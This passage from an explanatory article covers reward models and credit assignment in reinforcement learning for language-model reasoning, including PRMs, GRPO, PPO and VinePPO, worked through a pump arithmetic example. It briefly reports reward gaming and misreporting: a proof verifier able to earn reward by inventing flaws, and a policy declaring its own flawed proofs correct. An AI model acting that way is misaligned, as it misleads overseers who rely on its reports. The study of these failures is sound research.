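| Wait, an hour has 60 minutes, so 1.5 hours is 90 minutes. | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Monday: 90 × 12 = 1,080. | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tuesday: 20 × 12 = 240. | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Together: 1,080 + 240 = 1,320. | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

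A well-trained ORM would follow the second column, with scores of about 0.25 at first, 0.88 after the repair and nearly 1 at the end. It would give the trace that was sound throughout about the same final score. A PRM trained on soft labels would give similar scores at each step, but if the lowest step score is used as the score for the whole trace, the repaired trace gets only 0.25.

The other PRMs score this trace very differently. With hard labels, every step counts as correct, including the wrong conversion, so the trace scores close to 1. With the first-error rule, every step counts as wrong, including the correct ones after the repair, so the trace scores close to 0, no better than if the model had never noticed the mistake. The rule that allows repair gives the turning point a high score, but taking the lowest step score as the score for the whole trace removes this benefit, because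 the first line is still wrong. A trainer who wants a higher recovery rate r would therefore need to check both how repaired traces are labeled and how the PRM's step scores are combined.

### Critiques before scores

An ORM or PRM of this kind outputs only numbers. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) object that these scores come without reasons and that this method makes little use of the model's ability to write. They add that a model trained to classify steps separately may give high scores to steps that depend on an earlier error.

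Open questions may have no right or wrong answer to learn from, so trainers often show people two answers, a and b, and ask which is better. If people prefer a, the loss is −log σ(r_a − r_b), where r_a and r_b are the model's scores for the two answers and σ converts their difference into a probability that people prefer a. With a difference of 2, this probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. Adding 10 to every score would not change the loss, so a score from such a model, unlike one from an ORM, does not estimate the chance that an answer is correct.

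Some newer reward models write a critique before giving a verdict. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes one of them, GenPRM, which explains its judgement of each step before labelling the step correct or incorrect, so the feedback also identifies the error. *PRO-Step* extends the idea to questions that require searching for documents, where a step needs both sound logic and support from the retrieved passages. A fixed checker would have difficulty assessing either. A critique is also a chain of reasoning, so it can go wrong for the same reasons as the trace it judges.

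### Answers that a program cannot compare

"x > 2" and "the interval from 2 to infinity" express the same condition, but a program that compares answers needs a rule to recognise this. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* looked at 168 answers on which OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with Math-Verify, a widely used checker, about whether the answer matched the reference. Human labels agreed with o3 in 94% of these cases.

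The source of the rewards made a large difference in training. A small Qwen3 model started with an average benchmark score of 13.3. After reinforcement learning on problems whose answers were equations, sets, matrices and the like, it scored 16.3 with rewards from Math-Verify and 31.8 with rewards from GPT-OSS-120B, a large general-purpose model. With general-verifier, a small model fine-tuned to compare answers, the score fell to 9.5. Yet general-verifier had agreed with the human labels in 83% of the 168 disputed cases, far more often than Math-Verify. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is evidently a poor guide to how useful a reward will be in training.

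All three still had a reference answer to compare with. For problems without one, the same paper proposes RLLM (reinforcement learning with a language model as reward model). In the first stage, a policy with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 16 solutions to each of a set of mathematics problems, and GPT-OSS-120B labelled them correct or incorrect. Qwen3-32B, a much larger model than the policy, then learned by reinforcement learning to write an analysis of a solution followed by a verdict, with a reward of 1 whenever the verdict matched the label. In the second stage, this judge scored the policy's attempts at 3,000 problems without seeing any reference answers. The policy received only the scores, not the written analyses.

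The policy's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions changed as follows:

| Source of the reward, without reference answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.20% |
| Best reward model that outputs only a number (7 billion parameters) | 36.12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge, prompted only | 35.67% |
| The policy's own starting model as judge, prompted only | 38.84% |
| Qwen3-32B as judge, prompted only | 41.88% |
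| Qwen3-32B as judge, trained on the policy's solutions | 43.41% |

Size alone does not seem to explain the trained judge's lead over the number-only reward models. It was far larger than they were, but the policy's starting model, with only 1.7 billion parameters, was also a better judge than any of them. Written reasoning probably helped, but it was not sufficient, since the Llama judge also wrote critiques and achieved almost nothing. Each competition has only a few dozen problems, so gaps of a point or two between judges mean little.

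RLLM had a large advantage over a checker only when the answers were hard to compare. In that case, training with Math-Verify and reference answers brought the policy to 35.67%, while training with a judge that could see the same reference answers brought it to 43.24%. When the answers were easy to compare, the policy reached 39.63% with Math-Verify and 40.87% with the judge. Hiding the reference answers made the judge about ten points less accurate but did not make the policy worse.

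### Scoring proofs

Proofs often have no final answer to compare. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning in *DeepSeek-R1*, but adopted one to score proofs later in 2025. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and then score it. The verifier gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound argument with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed proof. The middle score gives partial credit, which comparing final answers cannot do.

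Mathematicians first scored a sample of model-written proofs. A verifier model then learned by reinforcement learning to critique and score proofs, with a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the expert's. The verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score but inventing the flaws. A second model, the meta-verifier, was therefore trained on expert ratings of critiques to judge whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score. The verifier's original reward was then multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of scoring accuracy, although critique quality was measured by the meta-verifier itself.

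The policy had to write a proof and then assess it. Its reward, provided that it followed the required format, was

R = 0.76 · (proof score) + 0.24 · (accuracy of its own score × quality of its assessment)

A sound proof earns a reward of 1 if the policy's assessment of it is fully accurate. A fatally flawed proof earns up to 0.24 if the policy reports the flaws, and nothing if it claims the proof is sound. Shao and colleagues added the reward for self-assessment because the policy tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found errors in them.

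As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and further checks tested whether the problems it reported were real. Each proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or 1 if no analysis found a genuine problem. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

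The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians, not the verifier, graded these proofs. However, the system used a lot of computation at test time, starting with 64 proofs of each problem, analysing each one 64 times and refining the best for up to 16 rounds. The competition scores therefore don't show how much of the success came from training with a learned reward. In a simpler test with one attempt at a time, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems, but the grader was the model's own verifier, and the model had been trained to score well with it.

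### What the flexibility costs

Comparing a number with a reference answer takes almost no computation, whereas a judge that writes critiques must generate one for every attempt. Training the RLLM judge took 128 H200 processors, and the judge has about 19 times as many parameters as the policy it scores. For open-ended requests, the judge compared attempts with each other instead of scoring them individually. Comparing every pair makes the computation grow with the square of the number of attempts.

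The judge also has to be accurate on the policy's own solutions. When Qwen3-32B was trained as a judge on other models' solutions, the policy trained with it reached 40.41% or 41.08%, slightly less than with the untrained judge. These judges had all become more accurate on solutions like those in their training data, but not on the policy's own attempts. Reinforcement learning keeps changing how the policy writes, so a judge that is accurate at the start may become less accurate later, which is one reason DeepSeek retrained its verifier between rounds.

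*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises a more basic objection to PRMs. Checkers had made final-answer rewards transparent and harder to game, and learned step scores lose both advantages. The paper instead proposes program-like checks on each step, such as whether the output has the declared type. These checks need no step labels, but a type check would accept a step that converts an hour and a half to 150 minutes, because the output is still a number of the right type.

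## How does one score at the end reach every step before it?

An outcome reward gives a whole reasoning trace a single score, however long it is. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts trace length at about 500 tokens for problems like those in GSM8K, and at about 23,000 on average when DeepSeek-R1 works on AIME 2025, a difficult school mathematics competition. Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each token or step contributed to the result.

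The basic learning rule gives every token in a trace the same score, so it can't separate good steps from bad ones within a single trace. Over many traces, however, it raises or lowers the probability of each choice according to that choice's own effect on the chance of success.

### From one score to every token

A policy has billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Let P(τ) be the probability that the policy writes the trace τ, and R(τ) the reward for that trace. The trainer wants to raise the average reward

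J = Σ P(τ) · R(τ)

where the sum runs over all possible traces. The gradient ∇J records how J responds to a small change in each parameter, and training moves the parameters a little way in that direction. The reward for a given trace stays the same when the parameters change, so only P matters:

∇J = Σ ∇P(τ) · R(τ)

Nobody can sum over all possible traces. But the derivative of log P is ∇P/P, so ∇P equals P · ∇log P, and

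∇J = Σ P(τ) · R(τ) · ∇log P(τ)

This is an average over traces the policy generates, so a trainer can estimate it from a sample. The formula uses only the value of R and therefore applies equally whether R comes from a checker, a reward model or a human grader.

The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Write a_t for the token at position t, s_t for the question and all the text before that token, and π(a_t | s_t) for the probability the policy gave it. Then

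∇J = average of R · [∇log π(a_1 | s_1) + ∇log π(a_2 | s_2) + …]

Each term in the brackets is the change in the parameters that would make one token more likely at its position. The same R multiplies all of them. This is the REINFORCE algorithm, which dates from 1992.

Many possible traces pass through the same point s, make the same choice a there, and then end differently. Their average reward is Q(s, a), the expected reward after that choice. Over many traces, multiplying by R therefore has the same effect on this choice as multiplying by Q(s, a), because the variation in R from the rest of each trace cancels out.

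### Why a baseline changes only the noise

A trainer can subtract a number b(s), called a baseline, from the reward without changing the average gradient, provided that b(s) depends only on the text so far and not on the next choice. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the standard proof. At the point s, the baseline contributes on average

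b(s) · Σ π(a | s) · ∇log π(a | s) = b(s) · Σ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over all possible choices a. The probabilities of these choices always add up to 1, so no adjustment can make all of them more likely at once.

A natural baseline is the value V(s), the expected reward from s before the next choice. The multiplier then averages to the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and the gradient becomes

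∇J = average of [A(s_1, a_1) · ∇log π(a_1 | s_1) + A(s_2, a_2) · ∇log π(a_2 | s_2) + …]

On average, this gives the same gradient as before. Choices better than the policy's usual choice at that point become more likely, and worse ones become less likely.

Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise. Suppose a model is equally likely to write "Together" or "In total", and the wording has no effect on the answer. The correct push is zero, but any finite sample produces a random push whose variance is proportional to the average squared multiplier. If 90% of traces succeed, subtracting the mean from raw rewards of 1 and 0 reduces that average from 0.9 to 0.09. If 25% succeed, it falls only from 0.25 to 0.19.

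A baseline can help greatly when the reward model is trained on preferences, because its scores may all be shifted by the same constant. If such a model gives 11 to good solutions and 10 to bad ones, and a quarter of the solutions are good, subtracting the mean score reduces the average squared score from about 105 to about 0.19.

### Eighty attempts at the pump problem

Suppose a model writes 80 traces for the pump problem, and half of them wrongly convert 1.5 hours to 150 minutes. A few of those traces recheck the conversion. Many traces with the right conversion go wrong later, for example by leaving out Tuesday.

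| What the trace does | Traces | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the conversion error, then rechecks it | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Makes the conversion error, then goes on | 35 | 0 | 0% |
| Converts correctly | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| All traces | 80 | 20 | 25% |

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1, uses the average reward of the traces for one question as the baseline. In the version that *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out, it then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards:

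score of a trace = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success scores 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure scores −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a trace gets that trace's score, including the tokens of a wrong conversion that the model later corrected.

The table also gives the advantage of each choice. The chance of success is 25% before the conversion and 10% (4 in 40) after the error, so the error has an advantage of −0.15. Rechecking from that point succeeds 80% of the time, so its advantage is 0.80 − 0.10 = +0.70. Continuing without a check has an advantage of −0.10.

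GRPO never calculates these advantages, but it pushes in the same directions. A network gives every possible choice a raw number, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If a choice has probability p, each trace that makes the choice moves its logit by (1 − p) times the trace's score, and each trace that chooses differently at the same point moves it by −p times its own score. (This treats a conversion or a recheck as one choice, although each takes several tokens.)

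With raw rewards of 1 and 0, only successful traces contribute to the net push. The error has a probability of one half. Four successful traces contain it and 16 do not, so the net push on the error is 4 × 0.5 − 16 × 0.5 = −6. After the error, rechecking has a probability of one eighth. Four traces recheck and succeed, while all those that continue without rechecking score 0, so the net push on rechecking is 4 × 0.875 = +3.5.

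| Multiplier | Net push on the error | Net push on rechecking after it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, 1 or 0 | −6 | +3.5 |
| Reward minus group mean | −6 | +3.5 |
| The choice's own advantage | −6 | +3.5 |
| GRPO score | −13.9 | +8.1 |

The first three rows agree exactly because the shares in the example match the policy's probabilities. In a real sample, the rows would agree only on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes every push for this question 2.3 times larger but doesn't change its direction. If the trainer averages the pushes in the first row over the 80 traces and applies them with a step size of 1, the probability of the error falls from 50% to 46%, and the probability of rechecking after it rises from 12.5% to 13.5%. Neither change requires anyone to label the conversion as wrong or the recheck as useful.

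For a choice between two options, the net push toward the first with raw rewards is N · p(1 − p) · d, where N is the number of traces that reach the choice, p is the probability that the policy picks the first option, and d is that option's success rate minus the other's. For rechecking, this is 40 × 0.125 × 0.875 × 0.80 = 3.5. If the policy never rechecks, p is 0 and so is the push, however useful a check would be.

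Real training differs from the example in several ways. A network uses the same parameters for all its choices, so a push against one bad conversion can also affect other conversions, for better or worse. The GRPO formula in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* divides each trace's contribution by its number of tokens, which weakens the push on every token of a long trace. If the rechecked traces were twice as long as the others, the push towards rechecking would fall from 3.5 to about 2.3 relative to the rest.

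GRPO also limits how far one batch of traces can change a token's probability. *ProAS* (2026) derives the gradient with this limit included and points out that the gradient stops pushing the probability only once it has moved far enough in the direction the score favours. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the gradient still pushes it back.

### Do successful traces reinforce their own mistakes?

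Four of the 80 traces contain the line "1.5 hours is 150 minutes" and still end in 1,320. GRPO scores that line +1.73 in each of them. In *AGENTICRAG-R1*, Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2026) formalize this observation as a theorem they call "error amplification". Their paper is about a system that searches documents to answer questions, but the theorem covers any multi-step reasoning.

They treat the outcome reward r as if it were shared equally among the T steps, so that each step gets r/T. For an erroneous step, training with step size μ then changes the parameters by μ · (r/T) · ∇log π, where π is the probability of that step. To a first approximation, this multiplies the probability of the step by

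1 + μ · (r/T) · ‖∇log π‖²

The squared length ‖∇log π‖² cannot be negative. If the trace succeeded, r is positive, so the update makes the error more likely even though the error made success harder.

This is correct for a single successful trace. Jiang and colleagues then add up the effect over many rounds of training and conclude that the error grows steadily. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the sum leaves out the other traces that reach the same point. In the pump example with raw rewards, no trace ever gets a negative score, but the error still becomes less likely. Four successes reinforce it and 16 reinforce the correct conversion, and raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other. Jiang and colleagues note in a footnote that the theorem ignores group normalisation, but normalisation isn't what prevents the amplification, since the first row of the table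 above has none.

The objection does have some force in small samples. In the example, one in five successful traces contains the repaired error. If a group of 16 traces has only one success, there is a 20% chance that this success contains the repaired error, and the update from that group then makes the error more likely. Over many groups, the updates that make the error less likely outweigh these.

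It also holds when an error does not lower the chance of success. An advantage measures how a choice affects success under the current policy, which changes during training. Suppose training raises the rate of rechecking after the conversion error from one in eight to one in two and changes nothing else. Success after the error then reaches 40%, the same as after a correct conversion, so the reward no longer discourages the error. With still more rechecking, the reward would encourage the error, because in this example traces that recheck succeed more often than traces that convert correctly. A real model might avoid this by learning to recheck correct conversions too, but an outcome reward does not penalise a mistake that the model reliably repairs.

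Jiang and colleagues address this with a backtracking action that removes a rejected step from the model's context, so that the step no longer shares in the reward. Their system outperforms the methods they compare it with, but the results don't test the theorem because the system also has a new kind of memory, a reward model that scores individual searches and memory operations, and a filter that discards uninformative traces, all on top of an outcome reward based on known answers.

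Mishra and colleagues also call GRPO's uniform credit a "fundamental credit assignment failure". For tasks with rewards along the way, they derive a bias that grows with each stage, because GRPO subtracts the value of the starting point when it should subtract the value of the current point. But the difference between these values depends only on what has happened so far, as do the past rewards that make up the rest of their bias. Their own proof about baselines shows that such a term averages to zero, so they have found a source of noise rather than bias.

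### What averaging leaves behind

In a small group of traces, the noise can be as large as the signal. If "Together" and "In total" each appear in 40 of the 80 traces, the 20 successes will rarely divide evenly between them. Chance typically gives one phrase a push of about +2 and the other about −2, compared with −6 for the error and +3.5 for rechecking. In a group of 16 traces with the same proportions, the error gets −1.2 and rechecking +0.7, while a meaningless difference in wording typically gets about 0.9 in either direction, so one group of this size can hardly distinguish a useful habit from a choice of words.

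Longer traces make this worse. Every uncertain token adds a random push to the same parameters, and these pushes add up like a random walk, so four times as many uncertain tokens produce about twice the noise, while the signal from a single decisive step doesn't grow. A trace of 23,000 tokens is 46 times as long as one of 500. If the same share of its tokens is uncertain, it has nearly seven times the noise, and training needs about 46 times as many traces to make up for it. The problem is even worse for models that act as agents. Zhang cites a programming set-up with about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt, and notes that one wrong action on turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

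If every trace in a group gets the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. In a group of 16 traces, all of them fail only 1% of the time when the model's success rate is 25%, but 85% of the time when it is 1%, and 98% when it is 0.1%. Similarly, a model that is right 99% of the time produces 16 successes in 85% of groups. Mishra and colleagues see an advantage in this, since training automatically concentrates on questions that the model sometimes gets right. However, GRPO also learns most slowly from the hardest problems as a result. *EP-GRPO* (2026) proposes adding a second score for each token, based on how the policy's probabilities have changed, which still provides a signal when all the rewards in a group are equal.

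A learned reward model may avoid this problem because it seldom gives 16 solutions exactly the same score. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. If eight wrong solutions score 0.02 and eight other wrong solutions score 0.03, the first eight get an advantage of −1 and the others +1, just as if half had been right and half wrong. This helps only if the reward model's ranking of wrong solutions reflects real differences in their quality.

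Mishra and colleagues argue that uniform credit also limits what a model can learn from a group of traces. They trained Nemotron-4B on GSM8K with a checker, in groups of two, four and eight traces, and measured how many independent directions each group contributed to the gradient. They found about two for every group size, which is the maximum for a group of two. The model still learned faster with larger groups, and a batch normally covers many questions, each of which can add its own directions. The finding is a reason to expect diminishing returns from larger groups, but it doesn't show that GRPO can't learn which steps matter.

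### Three ways to estimate an advantage

The noise would be lower if training could estimate the value, or chance of success, at every point in a trace. In the repaired pump trace, the value starts at 0.25, drops to 0.10 after the wrong conversion, rises to 0.80 after the recheck and reaches 1 when the answer is confirmed correct. When the only reward comes at the end, the advantage of each step is the change in value it brings.

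| Method | Wrong conversion | Recheck | Rest of the trace | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, before division by the standard deviation | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 | One average for the whole question |
| PPO, if its value network were perfect | −0.15 | +0.70 | +0.20 | A second network |
| VinePPO, on average | −0.15 | +0.70 | +0.20 | New continuations from each step |

In the second and third rows, the three numbers add up to 0.75, the reward minus the value at the start. These methods split that total among the steps, and the wrong conversion gets a negative share even though the trace succeeded.

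Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the oldest of the three. It trains a second network, the value network or critic, to predict the final reward from a partial trace. The ORM that Cobbe and colleagues trained does much the same job, but PPO keeps retraining its value network as the policy changes. For a policy with 7 billion parameters, the value network and the data needed to train it take up 112 GB of memory.

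The value network may not be worth training. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) trained two models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K and MATH, with rewards from a checker. To find the true value at each step, they had the policy write 256 continuations and counted how many succeeded. For DeepSeekMath on MATH, the value network's predictions were often far off. The share within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to only about 65% by the end of training. For most of the training, the network was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

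The value network was well trained by a standard measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variation in rewards, but its errors grew towards the end of a trace. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it memorised the early steps, which are similar across traces, and failed to generalise to the more varied later ones. These errors may explain why GRPO, which doesn't try to divide credit among the steps of a trace, often does about as well as PPO.

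VinePPO, their alternative, replaces the value network with sampling. The policy writes nine new continuations from the end of each step, and the share that succeed is the estimated value at that point. The continuations are used only to estimate values. Wang and colleagues used almost the same procedure in *Math-Shepherd* to label steps for a PRM, but VinePPO samples from the policy under training and uses the estimates directly. All tokens in a step share one advantage.

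The estimates are noisy but correct on average. With nine continuations starting before the conversion error and nine starting after it, the estimated advantage would average −0.15, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. With the GRPO baseline, the error's multiplier from one trace has the same average but a standard deviation of 0.30. In training, more continuations improved accuracy, though even one per step worked reasonably well. Zhang cautions that feeding a partial text back into a model does not exactly restore the state it was in when it wrote that text, which can add some noise.

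VinePPO had the highest accuracy of the methods tested, including PPO and GRPO, on both models and both sets of problems, with a larger lead on MATH. Each round of training took up to twice as long as with PPO for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller one. But VinePPO needed far fewer rounds, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time for the larger model and a third of the time for the smaller one. PPO and VinePPO differed only in how they estimated values, so this is good evidence that better credit assignment helps. When methods had the same accuracy on the training problems, VinePPO also had higher accuracy on new problems.

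The experiments used small models and mostly short solutions. VinePPO relies on continuations that GRPO does not need, and the number of tokens they take rises steeply with the length of the trace. For a trace with ten steps, the continuations take roughly 45 times as many tokens as the trace itself. With 100 steps the factor is about 450, or some 10 million tokens for a trace of 23,000.

### How the chance of success moves along real traces

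Better estimates are most useful if success depends on a few steps. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at Apple examined whether it does, without training any model. They defined the potential of a partial trace as its value when success earns a reward of 1, and estimated it from 128 continuations scored against known answers.

For their main results, they had six models each write 128 solutions to all 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, kept the solutions with the right answer, and left out problems that a model always solved. They divided each solution into 20 pieces and looked for four patterns in how the chance of success changed. An insight is a rise of at least 40 percentage points from one piece to the next. A tangent is a total drop of at least 30 points. In a late spike, the chance of success is still below 5% just before the end. A steady trace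 never drops by more than 10 points between neighbouring pieces.

| Model | Tangent | Insight | Steady | Late spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning model) | 41% | 55% | 15% | 10% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 40% | 37% | 17% | 5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 33% | 46% | 15% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning model) | 18% | 36% | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.5% | 62% | 42% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5% | 40% | 45% | 20% |

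Between 36% and 62% of successful traces thus contain a single piece that raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points or more. Kazemnejad and colleagues likewise found that most steps on MATH problems barely change the chance of success. Under GRPO, the many tokens that make no difference get the same score as the few that do, and add only noise.

Tangents, stretches of reasoning that make success much less likely, matter more for the objection that training reinforces mistakes. Up to 41% of successful traces contained one, and GRPO would still reward it. On MATH-500, an easier set, the share ranged from 11% to 40%. The study covers only successful traces, so it does not measure how often similar tangents lead to failure. Whether GRPO reinforces or discourages tangents overall depends on how often they appear in both successful and failed traces.

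Bachmann and colleagues prove that the potential never falls on average over successful traces. Individual traces can still fall, so the erratic curves don't contradict the theorem, although the paper describes them as going against it. In the pump example, the 20 successful traces start at 0.25 and average 0.34 after the conversion, even though four of them have dropped to 0.10. The paper also reports that reasoning models are more erratic, but its figures are mixed, since Qwen3-32B was steady more often than either Llama model.

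The count of steady traces is also somewhat uncertain. With 128 continuations and a true chance of 50%, an estimate will fall more than 10 points below the previous one about 5% of the time by chance alone, and each trace has 19 such pairs. This is much less of a problem for insights and tangents because their thresholds are high enough.

A mathematician would expect some of the decisive steps. In one trace, Qwen2.5-7B's chance of success fell when it tried an inequality that gave too loose a bound, and rose when it noticed a symmetry and when it found the root of a cubic equation. The last big gain came from simple arithmetic that the model tended to get wrong. In another trace, setting up and solving a system of equations barely raised the chance of success, while substituting the result into an earlier equation raised it a great deal. A human judging the steps would have assigned credit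 quite differently. But the progress can carry over to another model, since Qwen3-0.6B solved more problems when it was given the first 20% of a stronger model's trace.

Late spikes are mostly lucky guesses, in which the model states a correct answer that does not follow from the long trace before it. Such guesses inflate Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions has the right final answer, which researchers often use to measure a model's capability. Training that rewards only the final answer would raise the probability of every token in these traces, including the reasoning that had nothing to do with the answer.

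## Do rewards for single steps assign credit better than one reward at the end?

When a model forgets Tuesday in the pump problem, a single score at the end penalises its correct conversion along with everything else. Rewarding each step separately could credit the conversion and penalise only the conclusion. Training on step-by-step feedback is called process supervision, and training on final results alone is called outcome supervision. Process supervision takes more work because a person or a model has to judge every step. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on the aim. Step labels can help a reward model find errors without making the policy any better at reaching right answers, and a policy can reach more right answers while its reasoning stays faulty.

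### What a total reveals about its parts

Outcome supervision seems bound to lose information. Suppose a learned reward model scores one step 0.3 too high and another 0.3 too low. The total is still right, so training on totals alone gives no signal to correct either score. The errors matter once a new policy takes the overrated step more often than the old one did.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that such hidden errors do limited harm. They start from a fixed set of traces, each with the total of its step rewards. A reward model learns from half of these traces to give every step a score, so that the scores add up as closely as possible to the recorded totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards for the other half, and any method that needs step rewards can learn from the result. The trainer thus gets a PRM without buying a single step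 label. For any new policy, the reward model's estimate of the average reward is wrong by at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / N)

Here H is the number of steps in a trace, N the number of traces, |R| the number of reward models the learner can choose from, and δ the chance that the bound fails. C measures how well the old traces cover the new policy's behaviour. If C stays the same, doubling H multiplies the number of traces needed by eight, whereas exponential growth would square it.

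The proof depends on traces that cross. Suppose many traces reach the same position by different routes and leave it by different routes. If the reward model overrates one route in by 0.3, the totals for traces that take it are correct only if the model underrates every route out by 0.3. Traces that arrive by another route then have the wrong totals, unless the model overrates that route by 0.3 too. So the totals are all correct only if every route in has the same error and every route out has the opposite one. These errors also cancel for the new policy, however it combines the routes.

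C is the largest factor by which the new policy is more likely than the old one to reach a position and make a given choice there. For example, a trace might have 20 choices in a row, each with a good option that the old policy takes 50% of the time and the new one takes 90% of the time. If all routes meet again after each choice, C is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If routes never meet, only one sequence of choices leads to each position, so the ratios multiply and C is 1.8^20, or about 127,000.

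A language model that writes token by token strictly belongs to the second case, because each position consists of all the text so far. Jia and colleagues concede this when they discuss learning from preferences. The theorem's guarantees for outcome and process supervision are still similar, since C limits both, but neither guarantee is useful in this case. In practice, "1.5 hours is 90 minutes" and "an hour and a half makes 90 minutes" leave the solver in the same position, and a good reward model would treat them alike. The theorem doesn't establish how well real reward models do this, so it has to be tested empirically.

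The theorem also defines "process supervision" narrowly, as step rewards that add up to the total reward. If the only reward is 1 for a right final answer, every step before the last has a true reward of 0, and those zeros give a learner no new information. The theorem doesn't cover other kinds of information, such as a human label marking a conversion as wrong. It also assumes a fixed set of traces, whereas reinforcement learning keeps producing new ones.

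### Which step scores lead to the best policy?

Step scores computed from continuations, like the soft labels in *Math-Shepherd*, estimate the value of the position after each step. Using these values as rewards and adding them up can favour the wrong policy.

Suppose a solver starts a problem with either an exact method or a rough estimate, choosing each half the time. After the exact method, it finds the right second step half the time and then always succeeds. If it misses that step, it always fails. After the rough estimate, it succeeds 80% of the time whatever it writes next. Before it chooses, its chance of success is therefore 65%.

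| | Exact method, then the right step | Estimate, then any step |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 100% | 80% |
| Sum of values | 0.50 + 1.00 = 1.50 | 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60 |
| Sum of advantages | −0.15 + 0.50 = 0.35 | 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 |

A policy that maximises the sum of values would choose the estimate, because its high early value outweighs the better ending of the alternative. Jia and colleagues prove that in some problems this mistake reduces the reward by at least a third of the maximum.

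Advantages don't have this fault. As in the repaired pump trace, the advantages in a trace add up to its reward minus the value at the start. All traces for one question share that starting value, so ranking them by total advantage is the same as ranking them by reward. A line that leaves the value unchanged has an advantage of zero, so padding doesn't raise the total. Jia and colleagues show that the advantages of any policy can be used, including one that isn't being trained, as long as the estimates are accurate in the positions that matter.

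This concerns which policy is best in the end, not how fast training finds it. If the solver used to score steps fails from every position before the last step, every earlier step gets an advantage of 0 and the final answer gets all the credit. A solver that can recover from any mistake produces almost the same scores, because no step before the final answer lowers its chance of success. Either way, the step scores amount to an outcome reward. Useful step scores need a solver that succeeds from some positions and fails from others.

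Labels for valid steps have a different problem. If a trainer adds up the valid steps to set the reward, a trace with one fatal error still earns almost the full reward. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) illustrates this with a 100-step chain whose steps are each valid 99% of the time. On average, 99 of the steps are valid, but the chance that all 100 are valid is only 37%. Among 50 traces by a language model on GSM8K, 16% scored at least 0.80 by this additive standard but ended in a wrong answer.

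Rewarding the probability that every step is valid, instead of the sum of the steps' probabilities, corrects the objective but weakens the training signal. If each of H steps is valid with probability p, a small gain in p raises the product p^H only p^(H−1) times as much as it raises the sum. For 100 steps at 95% validity, that factor is 0.6%. Emadi suggests starting with the sum and shifting towards the product as the policy improves.

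### How far back does a final result carry information?

A late mistake usually shows in the answer. After an early one, a great deal can still happen, and Emadi calculates how quickly the final result loses track of it. Suppose a learner wants to tell whether a certain step is good or bad, using only final results. Let Δ² measure how different the two possibilities make the position right after the step, and let η be the largest share of such a difference that survives each later step. With d steps still to come, the number of results needed is at least

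(1 − ε)² / (η^d · Δ²)

where ε is the error the learner will accept. The number grows exponentially with the distance to the end. With a million results, η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, the learner can judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end. At η = 0.7, the limit is 32 steps. Doubling the number of results extends the first limit by less than seven steps.

The two-state model with an error rate e and a recovery rate r shows where the blurring comes from. Compare a chain that has just gone wrong with one that is still on track. Each further step multiplies the difference in their chances of being on track by 1 − e − r. With e = 1%, the difference shrinks as follows:

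| Recovery rate r | Difference after 20 steps | Difference after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 percentage points | 37 percentage points |
| 1% | 67 percentage points | 13 percentage points |
| 10% | 10 percentage points | 0.0009 percentage points |

When a model repairs errors well, an error hardly affects the final result 100 steps later, so the result gives almost no information about it. The effect is still clear at that distance if the model never repairs anything. The number of traces needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so at r = 10% a learner needs about 125 million times as many traces at a distance of 100 steps as at 20.

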